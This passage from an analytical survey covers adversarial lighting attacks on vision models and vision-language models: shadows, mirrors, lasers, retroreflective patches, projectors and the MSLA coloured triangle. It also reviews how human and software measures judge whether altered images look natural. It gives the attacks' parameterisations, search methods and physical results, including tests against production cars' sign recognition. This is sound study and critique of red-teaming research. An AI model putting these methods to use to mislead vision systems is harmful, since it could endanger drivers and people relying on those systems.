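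Repeatedly encoding and decoding a picture can change it considerably, even without relighting. The released versions of IC-Light build on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) repeatedly passed 179 images through that generator's encoder and decoder without editing them. Between the fifth and the 25th pass, the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell by 12.5 decibels, so the squared error grew nearly eighteenfold. One pass does far less harm than 25, but IC-Light also removes noise between encoding and decoding, which can alter the picture further.

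CLIP can fail when an image loses quality, even if the lighting stays the same. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) saved test images as JPEGs at decreasing quality settings, and every version of CLIP it tested became less precise on the CIFAR10 images. Those images are tiny, so compression destroys more of what they show than it would in a COCO photograph. The experiment does not show how often IC-Light's repainting causes such failures.

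The published figures give a rough upper limit on the effect of repainting alone. The photographs under random lamps also went through IC-Light, and EVA-CLIP lost only five points on them. Unless random light made the photographs easier to recognise, repainting alone accounts for at most five of the 14 points EVA-CLIP lost in the full attack. For OpenCLIP, the limit is 26 of 51 points. Similarly, the version of LightD that adjusted only colours and weight also used IC-Light, so repainting alone probably explains at most 37% of the drop in BLIP-2's caption scores.

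These limits cover only the damage that IC-Light does without an attacker's guidance. The search could add more, because ITA keeps whichever candidates score best. If one arrangement of lamps scores well because IC-Light blurs a zebra's stripes, CMA-ES will favour it just as it would favour one that casts an effective shadow. LightD's gradients can also lead it towards repainting errors. LPIPS and CLIP similarity discourage large changes, but they cannot distinguish a redrawn stripe from a shadow across it. People could check whether the relit pictures still show the same things, for instance by labelling them without seeing the originals, but neither study reports such a check.

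Experiments without a generative model such as IC-Light give better evidence that light by itself can cause errors. Li and colleagues attacked simulated household robots by changing the brightness inside the simulator, so no generator repainted the rooms. With random brightness, between 12% and 75% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the robot model and the task. Optimised steady brightness raised the range to between 47% and 100%. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) darkened indoor scenes by simulating how a camera sensor records less light, including the extra noise, and checked the method against real photographs. The vision-language models tested answered questions less accurately as the scenes became darker. Both experiments mainly changed how bright the scene was, whereas ITA and LightD also change where the light comes from.

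### Successors and newer victim models

ITA and LightD attacked models that were already old by 2025. OpenAI released its CLIP models in 2021, and BLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2022 and 2023. Later work on adversarial light has mostly moved to other methods. Zhao and colleagues (2026) shine coloured triangles of light into scenes. They reused ITA's 300 photographs and victim models, and reported larger drops in CLIP's accuracy than ITA achieved. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, optimise light against models that control robot arms. They found that a simple defence, training on images with varied appearance, taught the robot models to ignore most colour information. These two attacks and the 2026 attack on face swapping do not use a diffusion model for relighting, and none of them tests a current general-purpose assistant.

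Other kinds of adversarial image still fool much newer models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude describe an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. That attack alters the image to resemble a chosen target and does not model light, so the attacker has far more options than one limited to believable lighting.

Some tests have found that newer models perform much worse in ordinary bad light. In *SynDORBench* (2026), no model reached an F1 score of 0.8 on night scenes, though many did by day. (F1 combines the share of real targets that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1.) Brightening the night scenes with software recovered part of the loss. The best models overall were small versions of Google's open Gemma 3, so the result may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.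 *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tests darkened and brightened images and covers the commercial model Gemini 3.8 Flash, but a limit on output length cut off many of that model's responses before it gave an answer, which makes its errors hard to interpret.

Darkness also removes information that any viewer would need, so a model's failure at night does not necessarily mean that it would fail on a well-lit photograph with an unusual shadow. A direct test would give current models the pictures that ITA and LightD optimised against older models, along with copies that IC-Light repaints under the original light and copies under many random lights as controls. This test would not require a new search. If the current models handled the optimised pictures correctly, a new search against them would still be necessary, because an attack that fails to transfer to a model may succeed when optimised against it directly.

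## Attacks that use real light

The attacks described so far edit a finished photograph, so the attacker needs access to the image file. An attacker who changes the light on the object needs access only to the scene, and every camera pointed at it records the result. But the attacker has less control over real light. In ARA's robot-arm test, for example, a real bulb lowered the recogniser's score much less than the computed light did.

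### What a real scene changes

A lamp adds to the light already on a surface, so it makes less difference in bright surroundings. A lamp that adds 500 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface) doubles the light on its target in an office lit at 500 lux, but adds only half a percent in direct sun, which can reach 100,000 lux. A lamp also cannot darken anything, so an attacker who wants a dark patch has to block existing light.

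The camera then compresses the range of brightness it receives. In the standard encoding for screens, doubling the light from a mid-toned point can raise its pixel value from 124 to 170. Doubling the light from a brighter point might raise its value from 203 to 255, the maximum, after which more light has no effect on the value. Automatic exposure can also darken the rest of the picture in response to a bright patch.

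Distance and angle also change as a car approaches a sign, so the sign grows in the frame, its perspective shifts, and glossy highlights move across its surface. Attackers often account for this with expectation over transformation. They simulate the scene with random changes in size, angle, blur and brightness, and search for the light that misleads the model best on average. On any single view, this light works at most as well as light designed for that view alone.

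A bystander also has more clues than someone looking at a relit photograph. People at the scene can notice the lamp, watch a patch of light appear, or see it slide over a passing cyclist. Someone who later watches the camera's recording may have none of these clues, so an attack that looks suspicious at the scene can look ordinary in the recording.

### Shadows

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, chose shadows because they thought the patterns from earlier laser and projector attacks were easy to notice. Their attack casts a triangular shadow on a traffic sign, and the attacker adjusts the six coordinates of the triangle's corners. To simulate the shadow, a program multiplies the lightness of each covered pixel by a factor k and leaves the colour channels unchanged. In 400 photographs of real shadows, k averaged 0.43. At that value, a fairly pale surface reflects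 about one-seventh as much light as it does unshaded.

The search is black-box and uses only the classifier's confidence scores. It moves a swarm of candidate triangles around the sign, shifting each one towards both its own best position so far and the best position of any candidate. With k at 0.43, the attack succeeded on 98% of pictures from LISA, a collection of US road signs, and on 90% from GTSRB, a German collection. It typically needed about a hundred tries per picture.

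With paler shadows, at a k of 0.7, the success rates fell to 73% and 67%. If haze let half the light into the shadow, k would be about 0.75 on the same pale surface, which is beyond the range tested. Several lamps around a sign also make shadows paler, because each lamp lights the shadows cast by the others.

In an outdoor trial, Zhong and colleagues cast a shadow on one US speed-limit sign in sunlight and moved a camera towards it. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames and read "25" as "35" in 96% of them. The researchers had marked the sign's position by hand in every frame, so the trial did not test whether a car's software would find the sign. In a dark stairwell lit mainly by a flashlight, the classifier misread four signs in 95% to 100% of frames.

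A fixed object's shadow moves with the sun. Zhong and colleagues simulated this movement for eight German signs, with shadows designed for 8:30 in the morning, and the classifier's errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one example, the classifier read a speed limit of 30 as 80 for about two minutes, then as 20 for 46 seconds, and then correctly again. They present the movement as a way to schedule an attack, but it also limits the attacker to a short time each day, and the attack needs a clear sky.

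### Spots of light and reflected sunlight

A bright spot is harder to simulate than a shadow. Strong light washes out red paint and makes black paint reflect, and changing the lightness alone reproduces neither effect. In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a network on pairs of pictures, with and without the spot, to predict how a sign would look under the spot. The attacker then adjusts the position and radius of a circle of light, estimating the slope of the loss by comparing the classifier's scores for nearby circles.

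With 120 tries per picture, the simulated spots succeeded on 61% to 82% of daytime pictures and 87% to 99% of night-time ones, depending on the collection and the classifier. The gap between day and night was largest on GTSRB. Hsiao and colleagues suspect this is because GTSRB has few night pictures for a classifier to learn from.

They also tested four working signs on their campus, using sunlight reflected off a mirror by day and a flashlight by night. The classifier misread all four signs in both conditions. The researchers had first filmed each sign under the moving light for 20 seconds to adapt their simulation to it. The results are for individual photographs, so they do not show whether the error would last while a car approached.

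In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) also reflected sunlight, because earlier optical attacks had worked mainly in the dark. Their attack adds colour and a choice of shape. Eight numbers define a line: two for the centre of a circle, one for its radius, one for an angle on the circle, three for the colour and one for the transparency. A triangle or rectangle needs one more angle. The triangle always has a right angle, because two of its corners lie at opposite ends of a diameter.

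Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99% on digital images. A screen can show millions of colours, but their physical tests had only seven, and the reflected light did not match the colour of the material that tinted it. They therefore measured the reflected colours and used those in the search. They report that the attack also worked physically, with sunlight and with a flashlight. The sun's movement limits a fixed mirror much as it limits a shadow. The sun crosses the sky at up to a quarter of a degree per minute, so a reflected spot ten metres away can drift by about 4 centimetres a minute.

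Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, returned to shadows and patches of light, but their tests were digital.

### Headlights on reflective patches

Road signs shine at night because their surface is retroreflective, meaning it sends light back towards its source. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, studied retroreflective patches that match the colour of the sign by day and glare in the victim's headlights after dark. The attacker can adjust each patch's position, size, colour and reflectivity.

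Tsuruoka and colleagues measured how ambient light affects the attack by testing the patches every five minutes as evening fell. On a stop sign, the attack succeeded 42% of the time at 1,170 lux, 86% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux, about ten minutes before sunset. On a speed-limit sign, it still succeeded more than 90% of the time at 4,000 lux. The amount of daylight in which an attack works therefore depends on the sign as well as the light source.

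The camera's position mattered for some models. Against one classifier, raising the camera 25 centimetres above the headlights cut the success rate on the stop sign to 45%, and raising it 50 centimetres cut it to zero. One detector still failed at least 96% of the time. The attack on stop signs also worked better from farther away. In drives at up to 25 km/h, it misled research models in 87% to 100% of frames beyond 35 metres, but in as few as 28% at 15 to 20 metres. This may be partly because the angle between headlight and camera shrinks with distance, from about 1.9 degrees at 15 metres to 0.6 degrees at 50 metres for a 50-centimetre gap.

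The researchers then drove two 2024 production cars, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan e-Note, past a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times each. Altering the sign reduced the Toyota's recognition rate from 95% to 40% and the Nissan's from 90% to 25%. Many production cars store the signs they detect, which makes a real sign hard to hide, and Tsuruoka and colleagues note that earlier physical attacks on speed-limit signs had failed completely against commercial systems. The patch has an advantage here because it stays lit for as long as the headlights reach it. However, the cars travelled at only 5 km/h, and with 20 runs each, the true failure rates could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

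### Lasers and scratched lenses

A laser attack can vary the beam's colour, direction, width and strength. Early versions drew a visible line or spot. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) instead shines an infrared laser on traffic signs. People cannot see infrared light, but an image sensor without an infrared filter records it, so a camera with an effective filter should be immune. Tsuruoka and colleagues add that the attacker needs large equipment and must stay within 25 metres of the sign.

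Other laser attacks exploit how the target reflects light or how the camera records it. *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024) describes laser light that scatters off the reflectors inside a traffic light and misleads the software that reads the signal. Zhong and colleagues describe an earlier attack that flickers a light rapidly. Many cameras record an image one row at a time, so the flicker can leave stripes in it.

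An attacker can also leave the scene alone and change how the camera handles its light. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies small scratches on a lens or its cover that turn headlights and bright reflections into streaks. The attacker adjusts the properties of the scratch, which then stays fixed. On driving scenes from the nuScenes collection, the streaks made software that estimates distance from a single image place vehicles up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Real scratched covers also caused large errors. The attacker needs access to the victim's camera for a time, and the attack has little effect in diffuse light, which does not produce a clear streak.

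### Projectors

A projector gives attackers the most freedom because they can adjust every pixel of the projected image. In a recent experiment, the 800-by-800 image had 1.92 million adjustable colour values. The main difficulty is predicting what the camera will record when the pattern falls on a coloured, uneven object.

OPAD (2021) explicitly modelled how the projector, surface and camera change each colour, and it produced visible structured patterns. SPAA (2022) trained a neural network to predict the image the camera would capture, and it produced fainter patterns that look like noise. The network was trained from a single viewpoint, though, so the pattern became less reliable when the camera moved.

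In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) used a three-dimensional model of the scene to design light patterns that mislead classifiers. They photographed each object from 18 viewpoints under known light patterns, then represented it as small, soft-edged discs, each with its own colour and roughness. The model can predict how a new pattern would look from any of the 18 viewpoints. The search for a pattern averages the loss over all these views and three classifiers. If a candidate misleads the classifiers but the visible change exceeds a set limit, the next step reduces the change. Otherwise, the next step strengthens the attack.

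The test covered five scenes, each from 20 new viewpoints. The table shows average success rates across the three classifiers. CAPAA is a 2025 attack that uses one pattern against several classifiers but does not model changes in viewpoint.

| Attack | Any wrong label | A label the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58% | 7% |
| CAPAA | 57% | 19% |
| VIPA | 75% | 32% |

An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the object any label other than the one it usually gave under plain grey light. Some errors may therefore come from an awkward viewpoint rather than the pattern, but this affects all three attacks.

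Han, Deng and Huang then built three more scenes and varied the number of views in the search. The success rate rose from 51% with one view to 91% with 18, which is good evidence that modelling several viewpoints helps. The 18-view method had achieved only 75% on the original five scenes, so success also depends heavily on the choice of object.

VIPA needs a stationary object, because even a slight movement misaligns the pattern. Dark surfaces absorb too much of the light, and dense leaves on a plant hide parts of it from the camera. In one scene for which the researchers list the camera positions, the camera was never more than 75 centimetres away. These conditions are very different from those of a moving car in daylight. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of a rival method that uses stickers, criticises optical attacks for needing expensive equipment and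 particular lighting. The lighting objection applies widely, but the cost objection applies much more to projectors than to shadows or flashlights.

### A coloured triangle against vision-language models

Most of these attacks target traffic-sign recognisers or other classifiers with a fixed list of labels. The coloured-triangle attack by Zhao and colleagues, which they published in April 2026 as the Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attack (MSLA), targets vision-language models instead. It describes the triangle with nine numbers: two for the centre of a circle, one for the circle's radius, three for the colour, and three angles that place the corners on the circle. If the centre is (x, y), the radius is r and a corner's angle is φ, the corner lies at

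(x + r sin φ, y + r cos φ)

For example, a centre of (112, 112), a radius of 40 and angles of 0°, 90° and 225° give corners at (112, 152), (152, 112) and about (84, 84). Because the corners always lie on a circle, the program needs no complicated rules to keep the triangle valid. Under the size limit in the main tests, the triangle covers at most about 5% of a square picture.

The attack finds the nine numbers with a genetic algorithm, which imitates selection and inheritance. It starts with 50 random triangles and scores each one on the victim model. It then picks small groups at random and keeps the best triangle from each as a parent. New triangles combine numbers from two parents, with occasional random changes. The search stops when the correct label no longer comes first, or after 200 generations. This black-box search could take about 10,000 tries per photograph. The score to minimise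 is

log(p + ε) − H

where p is the probability of the correct label, ε is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero, and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the labels. Suppose two triangles both reduce p to 0.1. One moves the other 0.9 to "dog", which gives an entropy of 0.33. The other spreads it evenly over nine labels, which gives 2.30. The second triangle scores better, so the search favours general confusion over one confident mistake.

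Zhao and colleagues used ITA's 300 photographs and compared their triangle with the shadow and light-spot attacks. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Victim model | Clean | Light spot | Shadow | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 94% | 84% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 97% | 95% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 93% | 79% | 11% |

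These drops are larger than ITA's, although ITA relights the whole picture. The light spots that misled sign classifiers hardly affected CLIP. When Zhao and colleagues gave the triangle pictures to question-answering models, their scores for correct answers fell by 38 to 57 points out of 100. OpenFlamingo's score fell from 45 to 3.

The comparison does not include random triangles, so it does not show how much of the damage comes from the search. It is also unclear why OpenCLIP's accuracy under attack fell from 44% to 31% when Zhao and colleagues replaced plain p with its logarithm as the score. The selection step depends only on which of two triangles has the lower score, and taking the logarithm does not change that. Either the search also uses the scores in some other way, or results vary considerably between runs.

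The digital triangles are half transparent, so they may also change an image in ways that light cannot. If the program mixes the triangle's colour and the photograph in equal parts, as image software usually does, a pure blue triangle on a white plate halves the plate's red and green values. A blue lamp would add blue light without reducing the red or green. For their physical trials, the researchers reduced this mismatch by starting the search from colours they had recorded with the target camera.

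In those trials, Zhao and colleagues shone the triangles on everyday objects and filmed each scene for five to seven seconds with a phone on a fixed tripod. They then measured the share of frames that a model misread. The models described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. Zhao and colleagues do not state how many objects or videos they tested, so these examples show that the attack can work but not how often. They also did not test changes of viewpoint, since the phone stayed in one place.

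The models ranked differently under the physical attack than under the digital one. OpenAI's CLIP had the lowest accuracy under the digital attack, but Zhao and colleagues cite it as an example of a model that the physical attack fooled less often. EVA-CLIP, which resisted the digital attack best, was among the more vulnerable to the physical one. The number of trials is unknown, so this could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the digital accuracies of 11% and 29% as forecasts for real light.

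### Whether people would find the light ordinary

Most researchers in this area call their light stealthy without asking anyone whether it looks natural, but Tsuruoka and colleagues surveyed 50 people online. They showed participants 60 pictures of stop signs by day and night, from a driver's and a pedestrian's position. Participants rated whether they agreed that the sign looked natural, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The researchers excluded 13 people, mostly for failing an attention check. Among the rest, unaltered signs averaged 1.81, two versions of the reflective patch averaged 1.94 and 2.04, and two older sticker attacks averaged 3.69 and 4.19.

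The patches looked much more natural than the stickers overall, but the averages obscure how they looked at night, when headlights activate them. In the driver's view by day, the second version averaged 1.81, almost the same as the unaltered sign. At night it averaged 2.31, compared with 1.80 for the unaltered sign. From 20 metres away it reached 2.82, worse than one of the sticker attacks, because those stickers were barely visible in the dark while the patch shone. The attention check may also have made the results look better, because it asked people to look for unnatural elements in an unaltered sign and so could have removed the participants most inclined to suspicion.

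Shadows have the most ordinary cause, but Zhong and colleagues did not ask people about the ones they used. They require the change to be "imperceptible enough", although a shadow that removes six-sevenths of the light is easy to see. People only have to ignore the shadow, and they probably would ignore many shadows on a road sign. It is less certain that they would ignore a sharp triangle. Because the sun is a disc rather than a point, the edge of a shadow blurs by about a centimetre for every metre between the object and the surface. A crisp edge therefore means that the object casting the shadow is close to the sign, where passers-by can see it too.

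Windows and car mirrors throw patches of sunlight onto streets every day, which supports Hsiao and colleagues' description of their signs as visually unsuspicious. They point out that such light could mislead a classifier without any attacker. However, they suggest that circles may work better than other shapes partly because perfect circles of light are rare in the training pictures. If so, a circle could look odd to people for the same reason. Wang and colleagues' coloured shapes have fewer everyday explanations than a patch of white sunlight.

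People at the scene cannot see infrared light, but it has to appear in the camera's image to mislead the software, so someone reviewing the recording may notice an unexplained mark. A scratched lens also leaves the scene unchanged, but He et al. argue that a viewer would take the streak it adds to the recording for flare from a worn or dirty lens.

Han, Deng and Huang assess stealth by using software to compare two pictures, one with the adversarial pattern and one with plain grey light from the same projector. The differences are small, with the colour difference averaging about 1.6 on a scale where 1 is roughly the smallest difference that people notice side by side. This is evidence that the pattern is hard to distinguish from grey projector light. The comparison does not test whether a person in the room would find a projector pointed at an envelope suspicious.

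MSLA has the weakest claim to being non-suspicious. Zhao and colleagues call triangles "natural in appearance" and say that light often looks like a natural effect, but few things in a kitchen or an office cast a small, sharp, coloured triangle. The triangle might look natural at a concert or beside a stained-glass window. Elsewhere, a person could easily recognise the backpack and also notice the triangle on it, so the attack would preserve the content but look suspicious.

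## How naturalness is measured and what people notice

The only way to establish whether an image looks real to people is to ask them, but surveys are slow and expensive. Most researchers who design lighting attacks therefore rely on software scores, such as LPIPS, NIQE, PIQE and the Fréchet distance. None of these scores measures whether a viewer would find the lighting believable. Fazlija and colleagues found that software scores often did not match people's ratings.

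### What the software scores compute

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares an altered image with its clean image. A program feeds both pictures to a trained image network and records the features, the lists of numbers that the network's layers produce at each position in the picture. It scales each list to a length of 1 and combines the differences:

distance = sum over layers of [average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (a − b)‖²]

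Here a and b are the scaled features of the two pictures at one position, and w is a list of weights for that layer. The weights come from experiments in which people saw a 64-pixel-wide patch of a picture and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. LPIPS therefore estimates how different two pictures look, not whether either looks real. Patches this small also can't show whether the shadows in a room are consistent with its lamp.

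NIQE (natural image quality evaluator) needs only the picture under test. It discards colour and compares every pixel with its surroundings:

normalised value = (brightness − local average) / (local spread + 1)

In sharp, clean photographs these values follow a characteristic bell-shaped curve, and blur, noise or compression changes the curve's shape. NIQE describes the shape with 36 numbers for each patch of the picture, then measures how far the averages and correlations of those numbers lie from those of a collection of good photographs. A lower score is meant to indicate a more natural picture.

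This normalisation removes most of what a relighting attack changes. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120, and its surroundings have an average brightness of 100 and a spread of 9. Its normalised value is 20/10, or 2. If new light doubles all three figures, the value becomes 40/19, or about 2.1. The NIQE score therefore hardly changes when the light changes smoothly, however implausible the new light is, but it does change when the rendering adds noise or smears texture.

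PIQE (perception-based image quality evaluator) also works on a single picture, and it needs no collection of good photographs. It divides the picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, applies a similar normalisation and skips blocks that are nearly flat. It checks the rest for noise and for borders with so little variation that they suggest blur or heavy compression. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the share of faulty blocks and how severe the faults are. A portrait with a physically impossible shadow, such as a nose shadow that falls towards the lamp, could still do well on both PIQE and NIQE.

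The Fréchet distance compares two sets of pictures. A network turns every picture into features, and a program computes the average and spread of the features in each set. For a single feature with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the squared distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

The full version extends this to many features and the correlations between them. It uses only these summaries, so it can't measure how natural any one picture is. The distance also depends on the number of pictures, because chance errors in the averages and correlations inflate it in small sets. A small set therefore appears less natural than a large set of the same quality.

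### NIQE scores in LightD's results

Yang and colleagues used NIQE to argue that LightD's relit pictures look natural, and did not ask people to judge them. The table shows the NIQE scores for MSCOCO photographs, with the 2018 hue shift for comparison.

| Victim model and task | Clean | Hue shift | LightD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPCap, captions | 9.53 | 9.48 | 8.65 |
| BLIP, captions | 5.79 | 5.67 | 9.78 |
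| BLIP-2, captions | 9.52 | 9.31 | 8.35 |
| BLIP, questions | 5.79 | 5.66 | 5.72 |
| BLIP-2, questions | 9.52 | 9.39 | 8.24 |

When LightD attacks BLIP-2's captions, its pictures get better NIQE scores than the original photographs. When it attacks BLIP's captions, its pictures score worse than the originals, and even worse than those from EdgeFool (8.31), which exaggerates fine detail. Across all the models, tasks and datasets that Yang and colleagues tested, LightD's pictures beat the clean photographs in nine of 13 comparisons. This suggests that NIQE doesn't measure how real a picture looks, since an attack shouldn't usually make a photograph look more real than the original.

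The clean photographs' scores are just as odd. NIQE does not use the victim model, so the same photographs should get the same score whichever model the attacker targets. Yet they score 5.79 in BLIP's rows and 9.52 in BLIP-2's. Similarly, LightD's pictures for BLIP score 9.78 in captioning and 5.72 in question answering. Yang and colleagues explain neither gap. Image size may be the cause, since NIQE depends on fine texture, which resizing changes. If the clean and relit pictures were different sizes when scored, readers could learn little about the effect of the lighting by comparing their scores.

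The hue shift scores slightly better than the clean photographs in every row, although it can turn skin green. This result is to be expected from a score that does not account for colour. The figures therefore give little support to LightD's claim that its images look natural, but they are not evidence that the images look unnatural either.

### How SCOOTER collected its ratings

The SCOOTER study (Fazlija and colleagues, July 2025) collected complete sets of ratings from 346 people in six online experiments, one for each attack. The earlier plan, in *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024), was to use a slider from −100 to +100 and recruit 690 people per attack. The final version used the five-point scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real), with 0 for "Unsure". Simulations based on the first three experiments showed that groups of 50 people gave stable averages, so the last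 three experiments had 50 people each.

Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test, because many of the attacks change colours. They then read an explanation with examples and had to pick the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made the altered pictures with a photo editor, so participants did not learn to recognise a particular attack from the test.

In the main part, each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked pictures, one at a time and in random order. Six attention checks were mixed in. Three were badly corrupted photographs that any attentive person would call modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more.

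The real photographs came from a pool of 2,966 ImageNet pictures. Fazlija and colleagues chose pictures that showed exactly one labelled object and that the victim model classified correctly with high confidence. If a picture had a watermark, filter or discolouration, they cropped out the fault or removed the picture. The pool was therefore unusually tidy, and a strangely lit picture would stand out more in it than on a social network, where many photographs have filters.

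The victim model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist norm-bounded attacks of up to 4/255. Faint noise rarely fools such a model, so the attacks had to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this may be why some attacked pictures looked worse than the examples in the original attack papers. The same attacks might get better ratings against an ordinary classifier.

### Testing whether two averages are close enough

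SCOOTER uses an equivalence test because a small study can easily find no significant difference between two averages, even when the true gap is large. An equivalence test requires evidence that the gap is small.

Suppose real photographs average 0.9 and attacked ones 0.8, and the gap of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.15. The 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the gap, runs from about −0.15 to 0.35. This range includes 0, so a standard test finds no significant difference. But it also extends beyond 0.2, the largest gap SCOOTER accepts, so the attack fails the equivalence test.

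With many more ratings, the standard error might fall to 0.04, and the range would narrow to between 0.03 and 0.17. A standard test would then detect that people rate the attacked pictures slightly lower. The attack would still pass the equivalence test, because the whole range lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the study's limits for an unimportant difference.

Because each person rated a different random selection of pictures, Fazlija and colleagues estimated the gap with a mixed-effects model, which accounts for differences between people and between pictures.

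The 0.2 margin is harder to justify than the test itself. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and computed each group's average rating of the real photographs. In the experiment with the widest range, the averages ran from 0.75 to 1.11, or up to 0.19 from the overall average. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings vary by chance, not how much extra suspicion an attacker could raise and still succeed, which would depend on who looks at the picture and what they do if they have doubts.

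### What people made of the six attacks

Three of the attacks change colours: the hue shift, Natural Color Fool, and cAdv, which recolours parts of a picture with a colourisation network. The remaining three use diffusion models. DiffAttack alters the compressed version of a picture inside the model, AdvPP generates pictures that should stay close to the original in meaning while misleading the classifier, and ACA rebuilds the picture almost entirely.

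| Attack | Type | Attacked pictures | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Hue shift | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing does not by itself prove that people noticed the changes, but these gaps are large enough to show that they did. Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin, and Natural Color Fool's is more than 13 times. The average answer was between "Unsure" and "Probably Modified" for AdvPP, and close to "Definitely Modified" for Natural Color Fool.

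Fazlija and colleagues describe how each attack changed its images. Natural Color Fool often gave the whole scene a strong tint, and cAdv left distinctive patches of colour. DiffAttack produced unnaturally smooth textures and sometimes garbled text. ACA made the main objects look abstract and lost detail in the background. AdvPP's changes were milder, mostly sharper edges and some warped background objects.

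People rated two of these attacks below the plain hue shift, even though both use libraries or networks meant to make the colours realistic and the hue shift has no such guidance. Relighting attacks that use a learned renderer may have the same problem, because a renderer that usually produces believable light may stop doing so when the search optimises for misleading the victim model.

The ratings of the real photographs also varied between experiments, although all six drew on the same pool. Real photographs scored around 0.9 to 1.0 in four experiments, but only 0.72 alongside ACA's pictures and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. In those two experiments, people also spent about eight seconds on each picture instead of about six. Fakes that were harder to spot seem to have made people doubt real photographs as well. Readers therefore need the ratings of the real photographs to interpret a rating of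 0.6 for attacked pictures.

In a seventh experiment, 50 more people rated 108 pictures from GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that optimises against several other models and tries to keep its changes small. The attacked pictures averaged −0.52 and the real ones 0.49, a gap of 1.01. This was slightly smaller than AdvPP's gap, but the attack still failed. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a similar result for text. Its 378 survey participants recognised 60% of adversarial texts as computer-altered.

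### How software scores ranked the same pictures

Fazlija and colleagues applied eight software measures to the sets of real and attacked pictures. They gave each attack five points for coming first on a measure, down to none for coming last, and added up the points. The table lists the attacks by how real people rated them, starting with the most real. The kernel distance is another way to compare the features of two sets.

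| Attack | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Kernel distance (lower is better) | Total points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1,865 | 0.049 | 17 |
| Hue shift | 1,329 | 0.041 | 21 |
| ACA | 793 | 0.235 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | 696 | 0.408 | 21 |
| cAdv | 548 | 0.074 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | 147 | 0.067 | 31 |

Natural Color Fool scored highest by a wide margin, although people spotted its images most easily. The Fréchet distance agreed even less with human judgment, ranking the six attacks in exactly the reverse of the human order. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot rely on such measures alone.

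The conclusion is sound, but the perfect reversal probably comes from differences in set size rather than a preference for ugly pictures. The sets contained only pictures that had fooled the victim model, and they ranged from about 240 pictures for AdvPP to about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. Small sets inflate the Fréchet distance, and they also cover fewer kinds of object than the full collection of real photographs, which increases it further. Natural Color Fool also came first on recall and coverage, which are higher when more of the real photographs have a close match in the set, and a large set can match more of them.

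A standard form of the kernel distance, which corrects for the number of pictures, gave a different ranking. It placed the hue shift and AdvPP, the two attacks whose pictures people found most real, in the top two, but it placed Natural Color Fool third. A fairer comparison of all these measures would use equal-sized sets of pictures made from the same scenes.

Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether 15 measures, including LPIPS, rank individual pictures as people do. Each measure compares an altered picture with its clean image. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and human ratings, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. TOPIQ, a newer measure, matched human ratings best for four of the six attacks, with correlations of 0.46 for the hue shift, 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA and 0.10 for AdvPP. The best correlations for the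 other two attacks were 0.15 and 0.17. LPIPS was not the best measure for any attack, so its correlation was at most 0.17 for four of the six.

Sparse ratings explain some of this weakness. Natural Color Fool's rated pictures averaged fewer than two ratings each, so a picture's average score depended heavily on who rated it, and no measure could match it closely. But AdvPP's pictures had about ten ratings each, and the best correlation for them was the lowest of all. SCOOTER therefore gives little reason to expect that ITA's LPIPS penalty makes its relit pictures look more real to people.

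### Ratings of shadows, lasers and stains

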